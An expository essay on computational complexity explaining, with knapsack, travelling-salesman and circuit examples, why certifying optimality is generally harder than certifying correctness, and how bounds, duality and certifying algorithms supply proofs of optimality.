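# Why verifying that a solution is optimal is harder than verifying that it is correct

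## What can be claimed for a solution, and what each claim takes to check

A solution is correct if it meets every stated requirement. It is optimal if it is correct and no other correct solution has a higher value. In ordinary speech, "the right answer" can mean either, but the two properties require different evidence, even in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

A bag can carry a total weight of 10, and there are four items to choose from, written as (weight, value): A (6, 12), B (5, 9), C (5, 9) and D (4, 7). The task, known as a knapsack problem, is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding the weight limit.

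Suppose the proposed answer is B+C. Two additions are enough to check that it is correct and find its value: it weighs 5 + 5 = 10, so it fits, and it is worth 9 + 9 = 18. These sums give no information about the other packings. A+D also weighs 10 and is worth 19, so B+C is correct but not optimal.

A+D is optimal, but to confirm this a checker has to account for every other packing in some way. There are 16 ways to take or leave four items. Seven are too heavy, and none of the nine that fit (counting the empty bag) is worth more than 19. A short argument from value per unit of weight shows the same thing without listing the packings.

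### Five claims

The table lists five claims someone might make about a solution x, roughly from weakest to strongest. S is the set of correct solutions, and v(x) is the value of x. The symbol ∈ means "belongs to", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

| Claim | In symbols | What settles it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: x meets every requirement | x ∈ S | A check of x against each requirement | One requirement that x breaks |
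| Worth at least k: x is correct and has value k or more | x ∈ S and v(x) ≥ k | The same check, and the value of x | A broken requirement, or a value below k |
| Better than a named rival r: both are correct and x has the higher value | x ∈ S, r ∈ S and v(x) > v(r) | A check of both, and their two values | A broken requirement, or a value of r that equals or exceeds that of x |
| Within d of the best: x is correct, and every correct solution is worth at most d more than x | x ∈ S and ∀y ∈ S: v(y) ≤ v(x) + d | An argument that covers every correct solution | One correct solution worth more than v(x) + d |
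| Optimal: x is correct, and every correct solution is worth at most as much as x | x ∈ S and ∀y ∈ S: v(y) ≤ v(x) | An argument that covers every correct solution | One correct solution worth more than v(x) |

For B+C, the first four claims are true if k is 18, the rival is B+D (worth 16) and d is 1. The fifth is false. Claims further down the table cover more of S. Correctness and a minimum value concern x alone. A comparison adds one other solution, which a checker can inspect because it has been named. The last two claims cover every correct solution, and in a sizeable problem nobody has ever written most of them down.

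The ordering is a little loose. Beating a rival worth k implies being worth at least k, and optimality is the fourth claim with d = 0. But an optimal solution may not beat every rival, because two solutions can tie for best, and a solution within d of the best may be worse than a particular rival.

A+D by itself proves that B+C is not optimal. A better solution counts as a refutation only if it is correct. A+B is worth 21, more than A+D, but it weighs 11, which is over the limit. No single packing can prove that a solution is optimal. Comparing A+D with B+C, B+D and C+D may make someone more confident that A+D is optimal, but a proof requires comparisons, or some argument in their place, that cover everything that fits. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the consultant John D. Cook raises the same worry about proving that a problem has no solution: "how do you know whether you've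 looked hard enough?" His question applies to optimality because calling a solution worth x optimal means that no correct solution worth more than x exists.

The fourth claim can be easy to check if the allowed distance from the best is large. The four items together are worth 37, and no packing can be worth more than that, so B+C, worth 18, is within 19 of the best. This one sum bounds the value of all 16 combinations. But knowing that a solution worth 18 is within 19 of the best is nearly worthless, and reducing the 19 to 1 takes a better argument.

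John D. Cook also notes that an unreliable AI system is tolerable where checking its answer is far easier than producing it. The first three claims meet this condition. A user who asks such a system for a packing worth at least 18 loses little when the answer is wrong, since two additions are enough to find the error. A user who asks for the best packing and receives B+C has no such protection, because B+C passes every check that can be made on it alone.

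### Counting look-ups

An unsorted list of n numbers, each under its own cover, shows the asymmetry more simply than packing does. The work of checking a claim about the list can be measured by how many covers a checker has to lift.

One look-up is enough to confirm that a list of n numbers has a 7 at position 412, but confirming that no entry exceeds 7 takes all n look-ups. If the checker stops after n − 1, having found nothing above 7, the last entry could still be a 3 or an 8. The entries already read are the same in either case, so no reasoning from them can give the right answer in both.

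Outside help does not reduce the number of look-ups needed to confirm that no entry exceeds 7. Someone who has read the whole list can tell the checker where to find the 7, and the checker can confirm it by looking at that entry, without having to trust that person. But a checker who does not trust them must still uncover every entry to confirm that none is larger. If some entry is larger, help is useful again, because the position of an 8, for example, lets the checker refute the claim in one look-up.

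### Polynomial time, certificates and verifiers

Most problems involve more work than lifting covers, so the theory of computation counts all the steps a procedure takes, as a function of n, which now stands for the number of symbols in the input. A procedure runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed k, it takes at most nᵏ + k steps on every input of length n. This is the definition in Stephen Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* (2022), the official description of a Clay Mathematics Institute prize problem. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some procedure answers in polynomial time.

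By contrast, the number of steps in some procedures multiplies each time the input grows a little. If n is 100, n² is ten thousand and n³ is a million, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to take or leave 100 items. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "fast". Stephen Cook points out that a program needing n¹⁰⁰ steps could never finish even for n = 10. Conversely, Aaronson (2017) notes in *P ?= NP* that a method taking 1.0000001ⁿ steps would be preferable to one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ at any practical size. Such cases are rare. According to Aaronson, most of the problems in P that people care about have methods whose running time grows like n, n² or n³. He also gives a theoretical reason for choosing polynomial time, which is that chaining a fixed number of polynomial-time procedures together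 produces another polynomial-time procedure. This would not be true if the limit were, say, n².

The measure applies to families of problems as they grow, not to a single problem of fixed size. A problem with only sixteen combinations, for example, is easy to solve by checking them all. So a theorem about packing problems in general does not show that a particular packing problem is hard.

A certificate is evidence that lets a checker confirm a claim without redoing the search behind it. A verifier is a procedure that takes the question and the certificate, and either accepts or rejects. Stephen Cook illustrates the idea with composite numbers, which have a divisor other than 1 and themselves. For example, 7 is a certificate that 91 is composite, and the verifier checks it by dividing 91 by 7.

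NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time. In symbols, a class of questions is in NP if there are a polynomial-time verifier V and a fixed polynomial p such that, for every question q of length n in the class,

the answer to q is "yes" ⇔ ∃w of length at most p(n) such that V accepts (q, w).

Here w is the certificate. The double arrow means that V must accept at least one certificate when the true answer is "yes" and reject every string when it is "no". Because of the second requirement, the checker can take a certificate from an untrusted source without extra risk.

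NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time" rather than "not polynomial". The name comes from an older definition based on machines that can follow many branches at once. Every question in P is also in NP, because the verifier can work out the answer without using the certificate. Whether every question in NP is also in P is the P versus NP problem. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

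"Is there a packing worth at least k?" is an NP question. If the answer is "yes", the packing itself is the certificate and can be checked by addition. "Is B+C optimal?" is a coNP question. coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have short certificates checkable in polynomial time, and here the answer is "no" and the certificate is A+D. If we ask instead whether A+D is optimal, the answer is "yes", and the definition of coNP supplies no certificate for that. Aaronson, discussing costs rather than values, says that asking whether some solution costs at most K is an NP question, but asking whether a particular solution has the lowest cost presumably is not, because no single solution is a certificate for a "yes".

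The same gap appears in the usual method for finding a best value, which Aaronson describes as a search that keeps halving the range of possible answers. In the packing example, the range runs from 0 to 37. The first question is whether any packing is worth at least 19, and the answer is yes. The next four questions use thresholds of 28, 23, 21 and 20, and the answer to each is no, so the best value is 19. The "yes" comes with a packing, A+D, that anyone can check. The four "no" answers come with nothing to check, so a person who did not run the search has to take them on trust. Verifying the last "no" would be enough, since if no packing is worth at least 20, none can be worth at least 21, 23 or 28.

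Bulut and Ralphs (2021) make this division in their definitions in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*. They study problems of maximizing a weighted sum under linear limits, where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers (the packing example is a small one). For a given number α, they separate three questions. The first is whether some correct solution reaches α, which is in NP. The second is whether every correct solution stays at or below α, which is in coNP, and one solution above α certifies a "no". The third is whether the best value is exactly α, which requires a "yes" to both of the others. It belongs to a less familiar class, Dᴾ, whose questions each combine an NP question with a coNP question. Bulut and Ralphs argue that the third question is the more natural one to attach to an optimization problem, although textbooks usually attach the first. A solution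 worth α already settles the first question, so for someone who holds one, the remaining difficulty is in answering the second.

Correctness can also be a universal claim, if a requirement covers many cases. *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) gives the example of a tautology, a logical formula that is true for every setting of its variables, such as "(x and y) or (not x) or (not y)". One setting that makes a formula false proves that it is not a tautology, but according to the paper, complexity theorists do not expect a short proof that a formula is one. The requirement that a computer program sort every possible list has the same form, since one badly sorted list shows that the program fails, but no number of successful runs proves that it will sort every list.

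Claiming that a correct sorting program is also the fastest means claiming that every faster program fails on some list. Refuting that claim requires a faster program and a proof that it sorts every list, so even the refutation may have no short certificate. The packing example avoids this complication because anyone can check a packing's weight and value by adding.

### Ruling out many alternatives at once

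It is tempting to put the whole difficulty down to the number of alternatives, and that would be a mistake. The checker with the covered list needed n look-ups because no entry carried any information about another. If the list runs from smallest to largest, the last entry is the largest and one look-up settles whether anything exceeds 7. (The checker does need some independent reason to believe that the list is sorted. Confirming it from scratch takes n look-ups again.)

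Factoring gives a less trivial case. A checker could confirm that no number from 2 to 88 divides 8,633 by trying all 87 candidates. But 8,633 = 89 × 97, and both factors are prime. Since a number breaks into primes in only one way, every divisor other than 1 must be at least 89, which rules out all 87 candidates at once. Stephen Cook and Aaronson both use this argument to show that a form of the factoring question has short certificates for both "yes" and "no". A divisor certifies one answer, and the complete list of prime factors certifies the other. Such a list is quick to check even for numbers hundreds of digits long, where trying every candidate is infeasible and finding the factors may be too.

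Fortnow considers a teacher who wants to put 40 students into compatible pairs. There are more than 300 billion trillion ways to pair them up, yet in 1965 Jack Edmonds published an efficient method for this kind of matching problem. A small made-up case illustrates how an argument can show that a pairing is optimal without examining all the others. Suppose three of the students are each compatible only with the same two classmates. Those two can partner at most two of the three, so every pairing leaves someone out. Since 40 is even, at least two students must be left out, and a proposal that leaves out exactly two is optimal.

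Stephen Cook also lists shortest paths, network flow and linear programming (the version of the problem Bulut and Ralphs study in which no unknown has to be a whole number) among the problems with practical polynomial-time methods. For any of these, a checker can test a claim of optimality by solving the problem again and comparing the values. Linear programming doesn't require this second solution, because the method can produce a certificate of optimality along with the first. A powerful computer might then find the answer and a phone confirm it, as John D. Cook puts it.

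A small change to the task can take all this away. If the students must be in groups of three, with everyone in a group compatible with the other two, nobody knows an efficient method. Fortnow counts this among the NP-complete problems, which are the hardest in NP in the sense that an efficient method for one of them would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Both tasks have far too many possible groupings to list, but only pairing has a known method that avoids listing them. Packing resembles the groups of three. Four items have only 16 combinations, which can all be listed, but for packing problems in general, checking that a solution is optimal is as hard as any question in coNP.

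## Why optimality has no short proof in general

The proof that checking a packing can be this hard is short and starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly a target t. With the numbers 4, 6 and 9, the answer is yes for a target of 13, because 4 + 9 = 13, and no for a target of 14. Subset sum is a standard NP-complete problem. Numbers from the list that add up to t are a certificate for a "yes", but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that covers every "no".

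### From a sum to a packing

The following recipe turns any subset-sum question into a question about whether a packing is optimal.

1. For each number a on the list, make an item with weight a and value 2a.
2. Add one more item with weight t and value 2t − 1.
3. Set the weight limit of the bag to t.

The packing to check holds only the added item. It is optimal exactly when no subset of the numbers sums to t.

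The added item fills the bag by itself, so every other packing leaves it out. A packing of the other items with total weight w is worth 2w, where w is a whole number no larger than t. If w equals t, the packing is worth 2t, which is 1 more than the added item. If w is less than t, the packing is worth at most 2t − 2, which is 1 less than the added item. So a packing beats the added item exactly when its numbers sum to t.

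| Numbers 4, 6 and 9 | Target 14 | Target 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Added item | weight 14, value 27 | weight 13, value 25 |
| Best packing without it | 4 and 9: weight 13, value 26 | 4 and 9: weight 13, value 26 |
| Is the added item optimal? | Yes | No |

The proof works because 2t − 1 falls between the value of a full bag and the value of a bag with one unit of weight to spare. No item is worth more than 2 per unit of weight, so one multiplication shows that nothing that fits can be worth more than 2t, which puts the added item within 1 of the best. The hard part is finding out whether any selection that fits is worth 2t.

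A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time recipe can turn any problem in the class into it. Checking that a packing is optimal belongs to coNP, since a better packing is a short certificate that the answer is "no". The recipe above turns the question "does no subset sum to t?" into a question about whether a packing is optimal, and the subset question is coNP-complete because subset sum is NP-complete. The recipe takes very little computation, since it only doubles some numbers and adds an item, so checking that a packing is optimal is also coNP-complete.

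### What short proofs would imply

If some proof format gave every optimal packing a short proof of optimality that a verifier could check in polynomial time, one could prove that no subset sums to t by writing down the matching packing problem and attaching a proof that the added item is optimal. The same would work for every other question in coNP, because they all reduce to packing. Every coNP question would then have short certificates for "yes", and NP and coNP would be the same class.

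Bulut and Ralphs describe the opposite, NP ≠ coNP, as "thought to be highly likely". Nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. This is because if P equalled NP, every NP question could be answered quickly without a certificate, whether the answer was "yes" or "no", and so NP would equal coNP. It is not known whether P ≠ NP implies NP ≠ coNP. If P ≠ NP but NP = coNP, every optimal packing would have a short proof of optimality, though finding it might be infeasible.

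If NP ≠ coNP, then for any proof format and any polynomial limit on length, infinitely many optimal packings have no proof within that limit. (If there were only finitely many exceptions, the verifier could store a list of them.) Better mathematicians or more capable AI systems would not help, because the short proofs do not exist. Factoring is different because a short certificate always exists and the difficulty is finding it. An optimal packing always has a long proof, which is the list of all packings with their weights and values.

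### Tours that someone might shorten

The classical result of this kind concerns the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, given the distance between each pair. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, studied methods that start from some tour and repeatedly move to a shorter, similar tour until there is none. They asked whether such a method could take fast steps and still stop only at a shortest tour. Each step would have to determine whether any shorter tour exists, and they proved that this problem is NP-complete. Deciding whether a given tour is optimal is therefore coNP-complete.

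Papadimitriou and Steiglitz start with n places, some pairs of which are joined by roads, and a path along the roads that visits every place once. No road joins the two ends of the path. They first proved that deciding whether there is also a closed circuit along the roads through every place is NP-complete, so having the path does not make the circuit easy to find. They then set the distance between two places to 1 if a road joins them and 2 if not. Following the path and returning to its start gives a tour of length n + 1, with n − 1 steps of length 1 and one of length 2. Any shorter tour has length n and uses only roads, so it is such a circuit. The tour of length n + 1 is therefore optimal exactly when no such circuit exists.

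Like the packing proof with its added item, this construction includes a solution that is easy to find but can be beaten only by solving a hard puzzle. The device is easiest to see in a later proof, in *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete* (De Biasi, 2014). The proof starts from a logical formula made of several clauses, all of which must be true, and adds the same new variable z as an alternative in every clause. Setting z to true then satisfies the whole formula. The proof translates this new formula into a map on which setting z to true gives a tour one unit longer than the number of cities. A tour one unit shorter exists only if the new formula can be satisfied with z false, which means satisfying the original formula.

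De Biasi wrote the proof after a dispute on blogs over whether it is right to call the travelling-salesman problem NP-complete, and later learned that Papadimitriou and Steiglitz had the result 37 years earlier. The NP-complete version asks whether some tour is no longer than a given length. *Computational Complexity for Physicists* points out that this kind of question involves judging a tour by an absolute criterion, not relative to other tours.

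In the packing construction it was easy to show that the added item was nearly optimal, but in general it is not easy to show this for a tour. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz raised the distance between places with no road between them in their construction. With 100 places, roads of length 1, and a distance of 102 for each missing road, the tour made from the path has length 99 + 102 = 201. If the circuit exists, the shortest tour has length 100, so this tour is more than twice as long. If the circuit does not exist, every tour must cross at least one missing road, and 201 is the best possible. So anyone who could reliably tell whether a tour is at most twice the optimal length could also tell whether the circuit exists. A larger distance gives the same result for ten times the optimal length, or any other fixed multiple.

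Unless P = NP, local search with fast steps cannot guarantee a tour within any fixed factor of the optimal length. This result depends on allowing a direct trip to be longer than a detour. For example, two places might each be 1 away from a third but 102 away from each other. If a direct trip is never longer than a detour, a condition called the triangle inequality, there are fast methods that guarantee a tour at most twice the optimal length, and Christofides's method guarantees at most one and a half times. These guarantees limit how far a tour can be from optimal, but they don't prove that it is optimal.

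### Exact values and unique winners

Someone may claim to know the best value without showing a solution that reaches it. Such claims belong to the class Dᴾ, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in *The complexity of facets (and some facets of complexity)* (1984). Deciding whether the shortest tour has length exactly B is complete for this class. The proof in *The Polynomial Hierarchy*, a chapter of Papadimitriou's textbook *Computational Complexity*, starts from the problem of deciding whether the first of two logical formulas is satisfiable and the second is not. It joins two maps, one per formula, into a single set of n cities. The shortest tour has length n if both formulas are satisfiable. An unsatisfiable first formula adds 1 to the length and an unsatisfiable second formula adds 2, so the length is exactly n + 2 only when the first formula is satisfiable and the second is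 not.

The chapter reports that the same holds for packing. A claim about the exact best value may have no short certificate, whether the claim is true or false. For example, A+D disproves the claim that the best packing is worth exactly 18, because A+D is worth more. But no single packing can disprove the claim that the best is worth exactly 20, which is false because no packing reaches 20.

In the 1980s, Krentel developed a theory of computing the best value when there is no proposed value to check. The textbook chapter describes this task using an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that immediately answers any NP question. Computing the length of the shortest tour, or solving a packing problem outright, is as hard as anything a polynomial-time procedure can compute with such an oracle, even if the procedure can choose each question based on earlier answers.

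An argument from the chapter shows why a maximum carries so much information. Suppose contestants answer a series of NP questions by writing a row of digits, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the largest number wins. Every 1 needs a certificate, but a 0 needs no support, even where the true answer is "yes". A number with a false 0 can always be beaten, because changing the earliest false 0 to a 1, with its certificate, gives a larger number whatever digits come later. So the largest number anyone can submit is the one in which every answer is true. A proof that an entry is the largest possible would therefore prove all of its "no" answers at once, and those are the answers that have no certificates.

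The number of questions needed depends on how large the answer can be. The largest group of mutual acquaintances among 1,000 people has between 1 and 1,000 members, so a search that halves the range with each question needs only ten. A packing problem with 100 items whose values run to fifty digits can need more than 170. The chapter therefore puts problems like the acquaintance one in a weaker class, though each "no" is just as hard to certify.

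Verifying that an optimal solution is unique is harder still when no solution is given. Papadimitriou (1982), in *On the complexity of unique solutions*, proved that deciding whether a travelling-salesman problem has exactly one shortest tour is complete for Δ₂P, the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time procedure can answer with an NP oracle. *Uniqueness in quadratic and hyperbolic 0-1 programming problems* (2013) proves that deciding uniqueness is also Δ₂P-complete for two other families of problems, in which each unknown is 0 or 1 and the value to be optimized involves products of unknowns or a ratio of sums.

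The problem becomes easier again when a solution is given. If someone claims that a particular packing is the only best one, a different packing worth at least as much refutes the claim, so the claim is in coNP. The same is true of tours.

### When correctness is itself a claim about every case

The packings and tours so far have been easy to check for correctness, but correctness can also be a claim about all cases, as with the program that must sort every list. For programs in general, correctness can be even harder to verify, as the halting example in "Whether AI models that check correctness well can also check optimality" shows. Is optimality harder to verify in general, or does it only seem so because the examples have been packings and tours?

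A case from linguistics supports the objection. In Optimality Theory, a grammar is a ranking of constraints, and the form people use is the candidate that does best under the ranking, with the highest constraint considered first and lower ones breaking ties. Eisner (2000), in *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in Optimality Theory*, gives a fast method for finding a ranking under which each observed form does at least as well as one particular competitor. But a ranking is correct only if each observed form does at least as well as all its competitors. Checking this for a single given ranking is coNP-complete, even when the forms have been observed in full. Checking that a ranking is correct is therefore already as hard as checking that a packing is optimal, even though the ranking doesn't have to be the best one.

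A fair comparison has to consider correctness and optimality within the same problem. Perri, Scarcello and Leone (2003) do this for the problem of explaining observations in *Abductive Logic Programs with Penalization*. In one of their examples, a person at machine a in a network of six cannot reach machine e, although e is running, and wants to know which machines are down. Five sets of failures would explain this, and the smallest consists of b and f. For logic programs that exclude certain circular uses of "not", checking that a set of hypotheses explains the observations takes polynomial time, but checking that no other explanation has a lower total penalty is coNP-complete.

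A logic circuit is correct if it gives the right output for every possible input. It turns yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output through gates, each of which applies "and", "or" or "not". The circuit for "(x and y) or (x and z)" has three gates. The circuit for "x and (y or z)" has two and gives the same output for all eight settings of the inputs. No circuit with one gate can compute this output, because it depends on three inputs and a gate reads at most two. This proof that two gates are the minimum is short, but circuits with hundreds of inputs rarely allow such a simple one.

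A circuit is correct if it gives the required output on every input. A single input with the wrong output refutes this, so correctness is a coNP claim. A circuit is the smallest correct one if, in addition, every smaller circuit gives the wrong output on some input. Even a refutation of this claim may have no short certificate, because it can require a smaller circuit and a proof that this circuit is right on every input. The same is true of the claim that a sorting program is the fastest.

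The table compares three forms that the requirement of correctness can take.

| When is y correct? | What must hold for x to be optimal, besides being correct? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| y passes a direct check | ∀y: if y is better than x, y fails the check | Packings, tours |
| ∃w: w is a certificate that y meets the requirements | ∀y ∀w: if y is better than x, w is not a valid certificate for y | Network diagnosis with unrestricted logic programs |
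| ∀z: y works in case z | ∀y ∃z: if y is better than x, y fails in case z | Smallest circuit |

Two quantifiers of the same kind in a row count as one, since a checker can treat y and w together as a single object. So when correctness has short certificates, a better solution along with its certificate still refutes a claim of optimality. The extra layer appears when correctness is a claim about every case, because "for every" and "there is" then alternate. Complexity theorists sort problems by the number of such alternations into a ladder of classes called the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP are on its first level. Claims of the form ∀∃ make up the class Π₂P on the second level, and claims of the form ∃∀ make up Σ₂P. (The section on debate between unlimited debaters reads the alternating quantifiers as moves in a game.)

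The textbook chapter places the smallest-circuit claim in Π₂P, reports that no lower class is known to contain it, and leaves open whether it is complete for Π₂P. More is known about formulas. Umans proved in 1998 that deciding whether a formula written as an "or" of several "and"s has an equivalent formula below a given size is Σ₂P-complete. A decade later, Buchfuhrer and Umans extended this to formulas of any shape, using a looser kind of translation that allows several questions instead of one. The claim that a formula is the smallest is the opposite of the claim that a smaller one exists, so it belongs to Π₂P. The conclusion that these claims have no short proofs in general still depends on the unproved assumption that NP and coNP differ. If they were equal, every level of the hierarchy would collapse into the first, and even the smallest circuit would have a short proof that it is the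 smallest.

An added quantifier does not always make verification harder. Bulut and Ralphs found a problem in which it is easier to verify that a solution is optimal than that it is correct. The problem is to find the smallest change in the values that would make an observed choice optimal. Suppose a traveller with the four-item bag chose B+C, and the size of a change is the largest change to any one item's value. Raising B and C by ¼ each and lowering A and D by ¼ each is enough, because B+C and A+D are then both worth 18.5 and every other packing that fits is worth less. To confirm that this change works, a checker has to account for every packing. But to prove that no smaller change would work, the checker only has to compare B+C with A+D, because A+D started 1 ahead and four changes of less than ¼ cannot close a gap of 1.

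In this problem, correctness is the claim about every packing, and the limit on how good a solution can be has a short certificate, though in larger cases the certificate may need several packings. Bulut and Ralphs prove that this pattern holds in general. Verifying that some correct change is as small as a given number is coNP-complete, and verifying that no correct change is smaller is NP-complete. They trace the reversal to a geometric duality between the solutions of a problem and the values under which those solutions are optimal. The rule that optimality is one quantifier harder than correctness therefore describes how such claims are usually written, and a problem with enough structure can be an exception.

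### Hard families and single problems

Complexity theorists measure a procedure by its worst case, the largest number of steps it takes on any input of a given size. If NP ≠ coNP, a coNP-completeness theorem therefore implies that some instances of a problem are hard. It does not show which ones, and it gives no reason to think that a particular plan someone wants to check is among them.

Size alone does not make a problem hard either. A set of 100 even numbers has about 10³⁰ subsets, but none of them sums to an odd target, because every sum of even numbers is even. This one-sentence argument proves that the added item is optimal.

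A more general method works for packing. A checker can go through the numbers one at a time and list the totals up to t that are reachable so far. With 100 numbers and a target of 10,000, this takes about a million steps. A similar table of best values solves ordinary packing problems. The method fails only when the numbers are very long, because a fifty-digit target has far too many totals below it to list. Few real weight limits are that long, and when the weights are modest, a checker can simply solve the problem again despite the coNP-completeness result. Small numbers do not help in the same way with tours, since Papadimitriou and Steiglitz proved that checking a tour's optimality is coNP-complete even when every distance is 1 or 2.

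Papadimitriou and Steiglitz also gave an example showing that a search can be fast despite a huge number of alternatives, contrary to what other researchers had inferred from the number alone. The example can be framed as a workshop with 20 hours available, one long job that takes all 20, and 40 short jobs that take an hour each. There are about 138 billion ways to fill the 20 hours with short jobs, but a manager can check that the long job is the better choice by adding up the 20 highest payments among the short jobs and comparing the total with the payment for the long one.

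The short arguments in these examples rely on particular features, such as even numbers, modest weight limits and jobs of equal length. Many problems have features like these, including some whose families are coNP-complete. "Asking for a proof of optimality, or for a bound" covers how to use them. Failing to find such a feature doesn't show that a problem is hard, because there may be a short proof that nobody has found yet.

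## Asking for a proof of optimality, or for a bound

A bound is a proved limit that no correct solution can exceed. A solution that reaches the limit is optimal, so nobody has to inspect the alternatives. In the packing example, one well-chosen number is enough to prove such a bound.

Suppose the owner of the bag charges 1.8 for each unit of weight. The table compares each item's value with the charge for its weight.

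| Item | Weight | Value | Cost of its room | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 10.8 | +1.2 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 9.0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 9.0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 7.2 | −0.2 |

A packing's value equals 1.8 times its weight plus its items' figures in the last column. A packing that fits weighs at most 10 units, so the first part is at most 18. Only A's figure is positive, so the figures add at most 1.2, and no packing that fits is worth more than 19.2. All the values are whole numbers, so the limit is 19, and A+D, which is worth 19, is optimal. B+C is worth 18, so the bound shows that it is within 1.2 of the optimum, or within 1 after rounding.

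A checker needs only the list of items and the price of 1.8, and it doesn't matter where the price came from. Any price p that is not negative gives a true bound, namely

10p + the sum, over all items, of whichever is larger: 0 or (value − p × weight).

A price of 0 gives a bound of 37, the sum of all the values. A price of 1.5 gives 22, and a price of 2 gives 20. A poorly chosen price makes the bound weak but never false, so a checker can safely take the price from an unreliable AI system.

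### Prices in linear programming

No price gives a bound below 19.2. Suppose the packer may cut items into pieces. All of A and four-fifths of B then weigh 10 together and are worth 12 + 7.2 = 19.2. The price argument also covers cut items, because a fraction of an item has the same fraction of its weight and value, so the bound can't be lower than the value of this packing.

With cutting allowed, packing is a linear programming problem. In general, such a problem asks for amounts xⱼ ≥ 0 of several activities. Each unit of activity j earns cⱼ and uses aᵢⱼ units of resource i, of which bᵢ units are available. The aim is to earn as much as possible. To prove a bound, someone chooses a price yᵢ ≥ 0 for each resource, high enough that the resources for one unit of any activity cost at least what that unit earns. Then

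Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ ≤ Σⱼ (Σᵢ aᵢⱼyᵢ) xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ (Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ) ≤ Σᵢ bᵢyᵢ.

The first step holds because the prices cover the earnings, and the last step holds because the activities stay within the available resources. So nobody can earn more than the total price of everything available. In the packing example, the resources are the room in the bag and the single copy of each item. Room costs 1.8 per unit, the copy of A costs 1.2, and the other copies are free.

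Finding the prices with the lowest total is another linear programming problem, called the dual. By the strong duality theorem, if the original problem has a best value, the dual has the same best value. Every optimal solution to a linear program therefore has a matching set of prices that proves it optimal.

This puts linear programming in both NP and coNP. If someone asks whether the best value is at least k, a solution worth k certifies a "yes", and prices with a total below k certify a "no". The numbers in both certificates can be short enough to check in polynomial time. Manyem (2018) writes in *Computational Complexity, NP Completeness and Optimization Duality* that strong duality led researchers in the mid-1970s to expect a polynomial-time method for linear programming. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method later proved them right. Certificates for both answers do not guarantee a fast method,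 though, since factoring has both and no polynomial-time method for it is known. Manyem leaves open whether every problem with strong duality has a fast method.

### When items cannot be cut

When items must stay whole, the best value can be lower than the best bound that prices give. In the packing example, the bound is 19.2 and the best value is 19, so rounding the bound down closes the gap. Rounding does not help in the packing built from the numbers 4, 6 and 9 with a target of 14. There, a price of 2 gives a bound of 28, but the added item is worth only 27. No price gives a lower bound, because if items could be cut, a packer could take the 4, the 9 and a sixth of the 6, which together weigh 14 and are worth 28.

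Matching, the problem of pairing compatible students, also requires whole numbers, but a better kind of bound equals the optimum. Take two groups of three students, where students are compatible only with the others in their own group. At most two pairs are possible, one in each group. Give each student a weight of ½, so that each pair has a weight of 1. The six students have a total weight of 3, which gives a bound of three pairs. No weights on individual students can give a bound below three, because taking half of each of the six compatible pairs uses every student exactly once and counts as three pairs.

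The missing fact is that a group of three has room for only one pair. An odd-set cover turns this into a certificate. It gives each student a whole number as a label, so that every compatible pair either includes a student labelled 1 or consists of two students with the same label, 2 or higher. If nᵢ students have label i, no pairing has more than

n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

pairs, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each pair uses up either a student labelled 1 or two students from one of the other groups. Labelling one group of three with 2 and the other with 3 gives a bound of 1 + 1 = 2. Edmonds's work on matching implies that some labelling always gives a bound equal to the largest number of pairs, so matching has short certificates for both answers too.

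### Certifying algorithms

The odd-set cover is a standard example of a certificate that a program can supply with its answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input x and returns an answer y with a certificate w. A separate checker accepts x, y and w only if w proves that y is the right answer for x.

Their introductory example can be restated as a host dividing guests between two rooms so that no two guests who quarrel share a room. If this is possible, the certificate is the division. If it is impossible, the certificate is a circle of quarrels with an odd number of guests, such as Ann with Ben, Ben with Cleo and Cleo with Ann. Guests around the circle would have to alternate between the rooms, which is impossible with an odd number. The host has to understand why an odd circle rules out a division, but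 doesn't need to know that every impossible case contains one.

As McConnell and colleagues point out, programmers can test an ordinary program only on inputs whose answers they already know. With a certifying program, every run is a test. If the checker rejects the output, either the answer or the certificate is wrong, and the user discards both. McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for shortest paths, network flow and matching.

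McConnell and colleagues also prove that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can be made certifying in a weak sense, using a construction they call artificial. This is consistent with the coNP-completeness of checking packings, because the certificates need not be short.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Researchers don't expect packing to have prices or labels that always match the best value, because every optimal packing would then have a short proof of optimality. The usual method for such problems is branch and bound. It divides the correct solutions into cases, proves a bound for each, and divides a case further whenever its bound is higher than the value of the best solution found so far.

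The packing built from 4, 6 and 9 shows how this works. The items weigh 4, 6, 9 and 14 and are worth 8, 12, 18 and 27, the limit is 14, and the claim is that the heaviest item alone is optimal. Three cases cover all 16 combinations:

- If the packing includes the 9, only 5 units of room remain. Only the 4 still fits, so the packing is worth at most 18 + 8 = 26.
- If it includes the 14 but not the 9, the bag is full and the packing is worth 27.
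- If it includes neither, the 4 and the 6 are worth at most 20 together.

No case allows more than 27. The search log lists the splits and the argument for each final case, and it is a certificate of optimality. A checker confirms that the splits cover every possibility and that each bound is valid.

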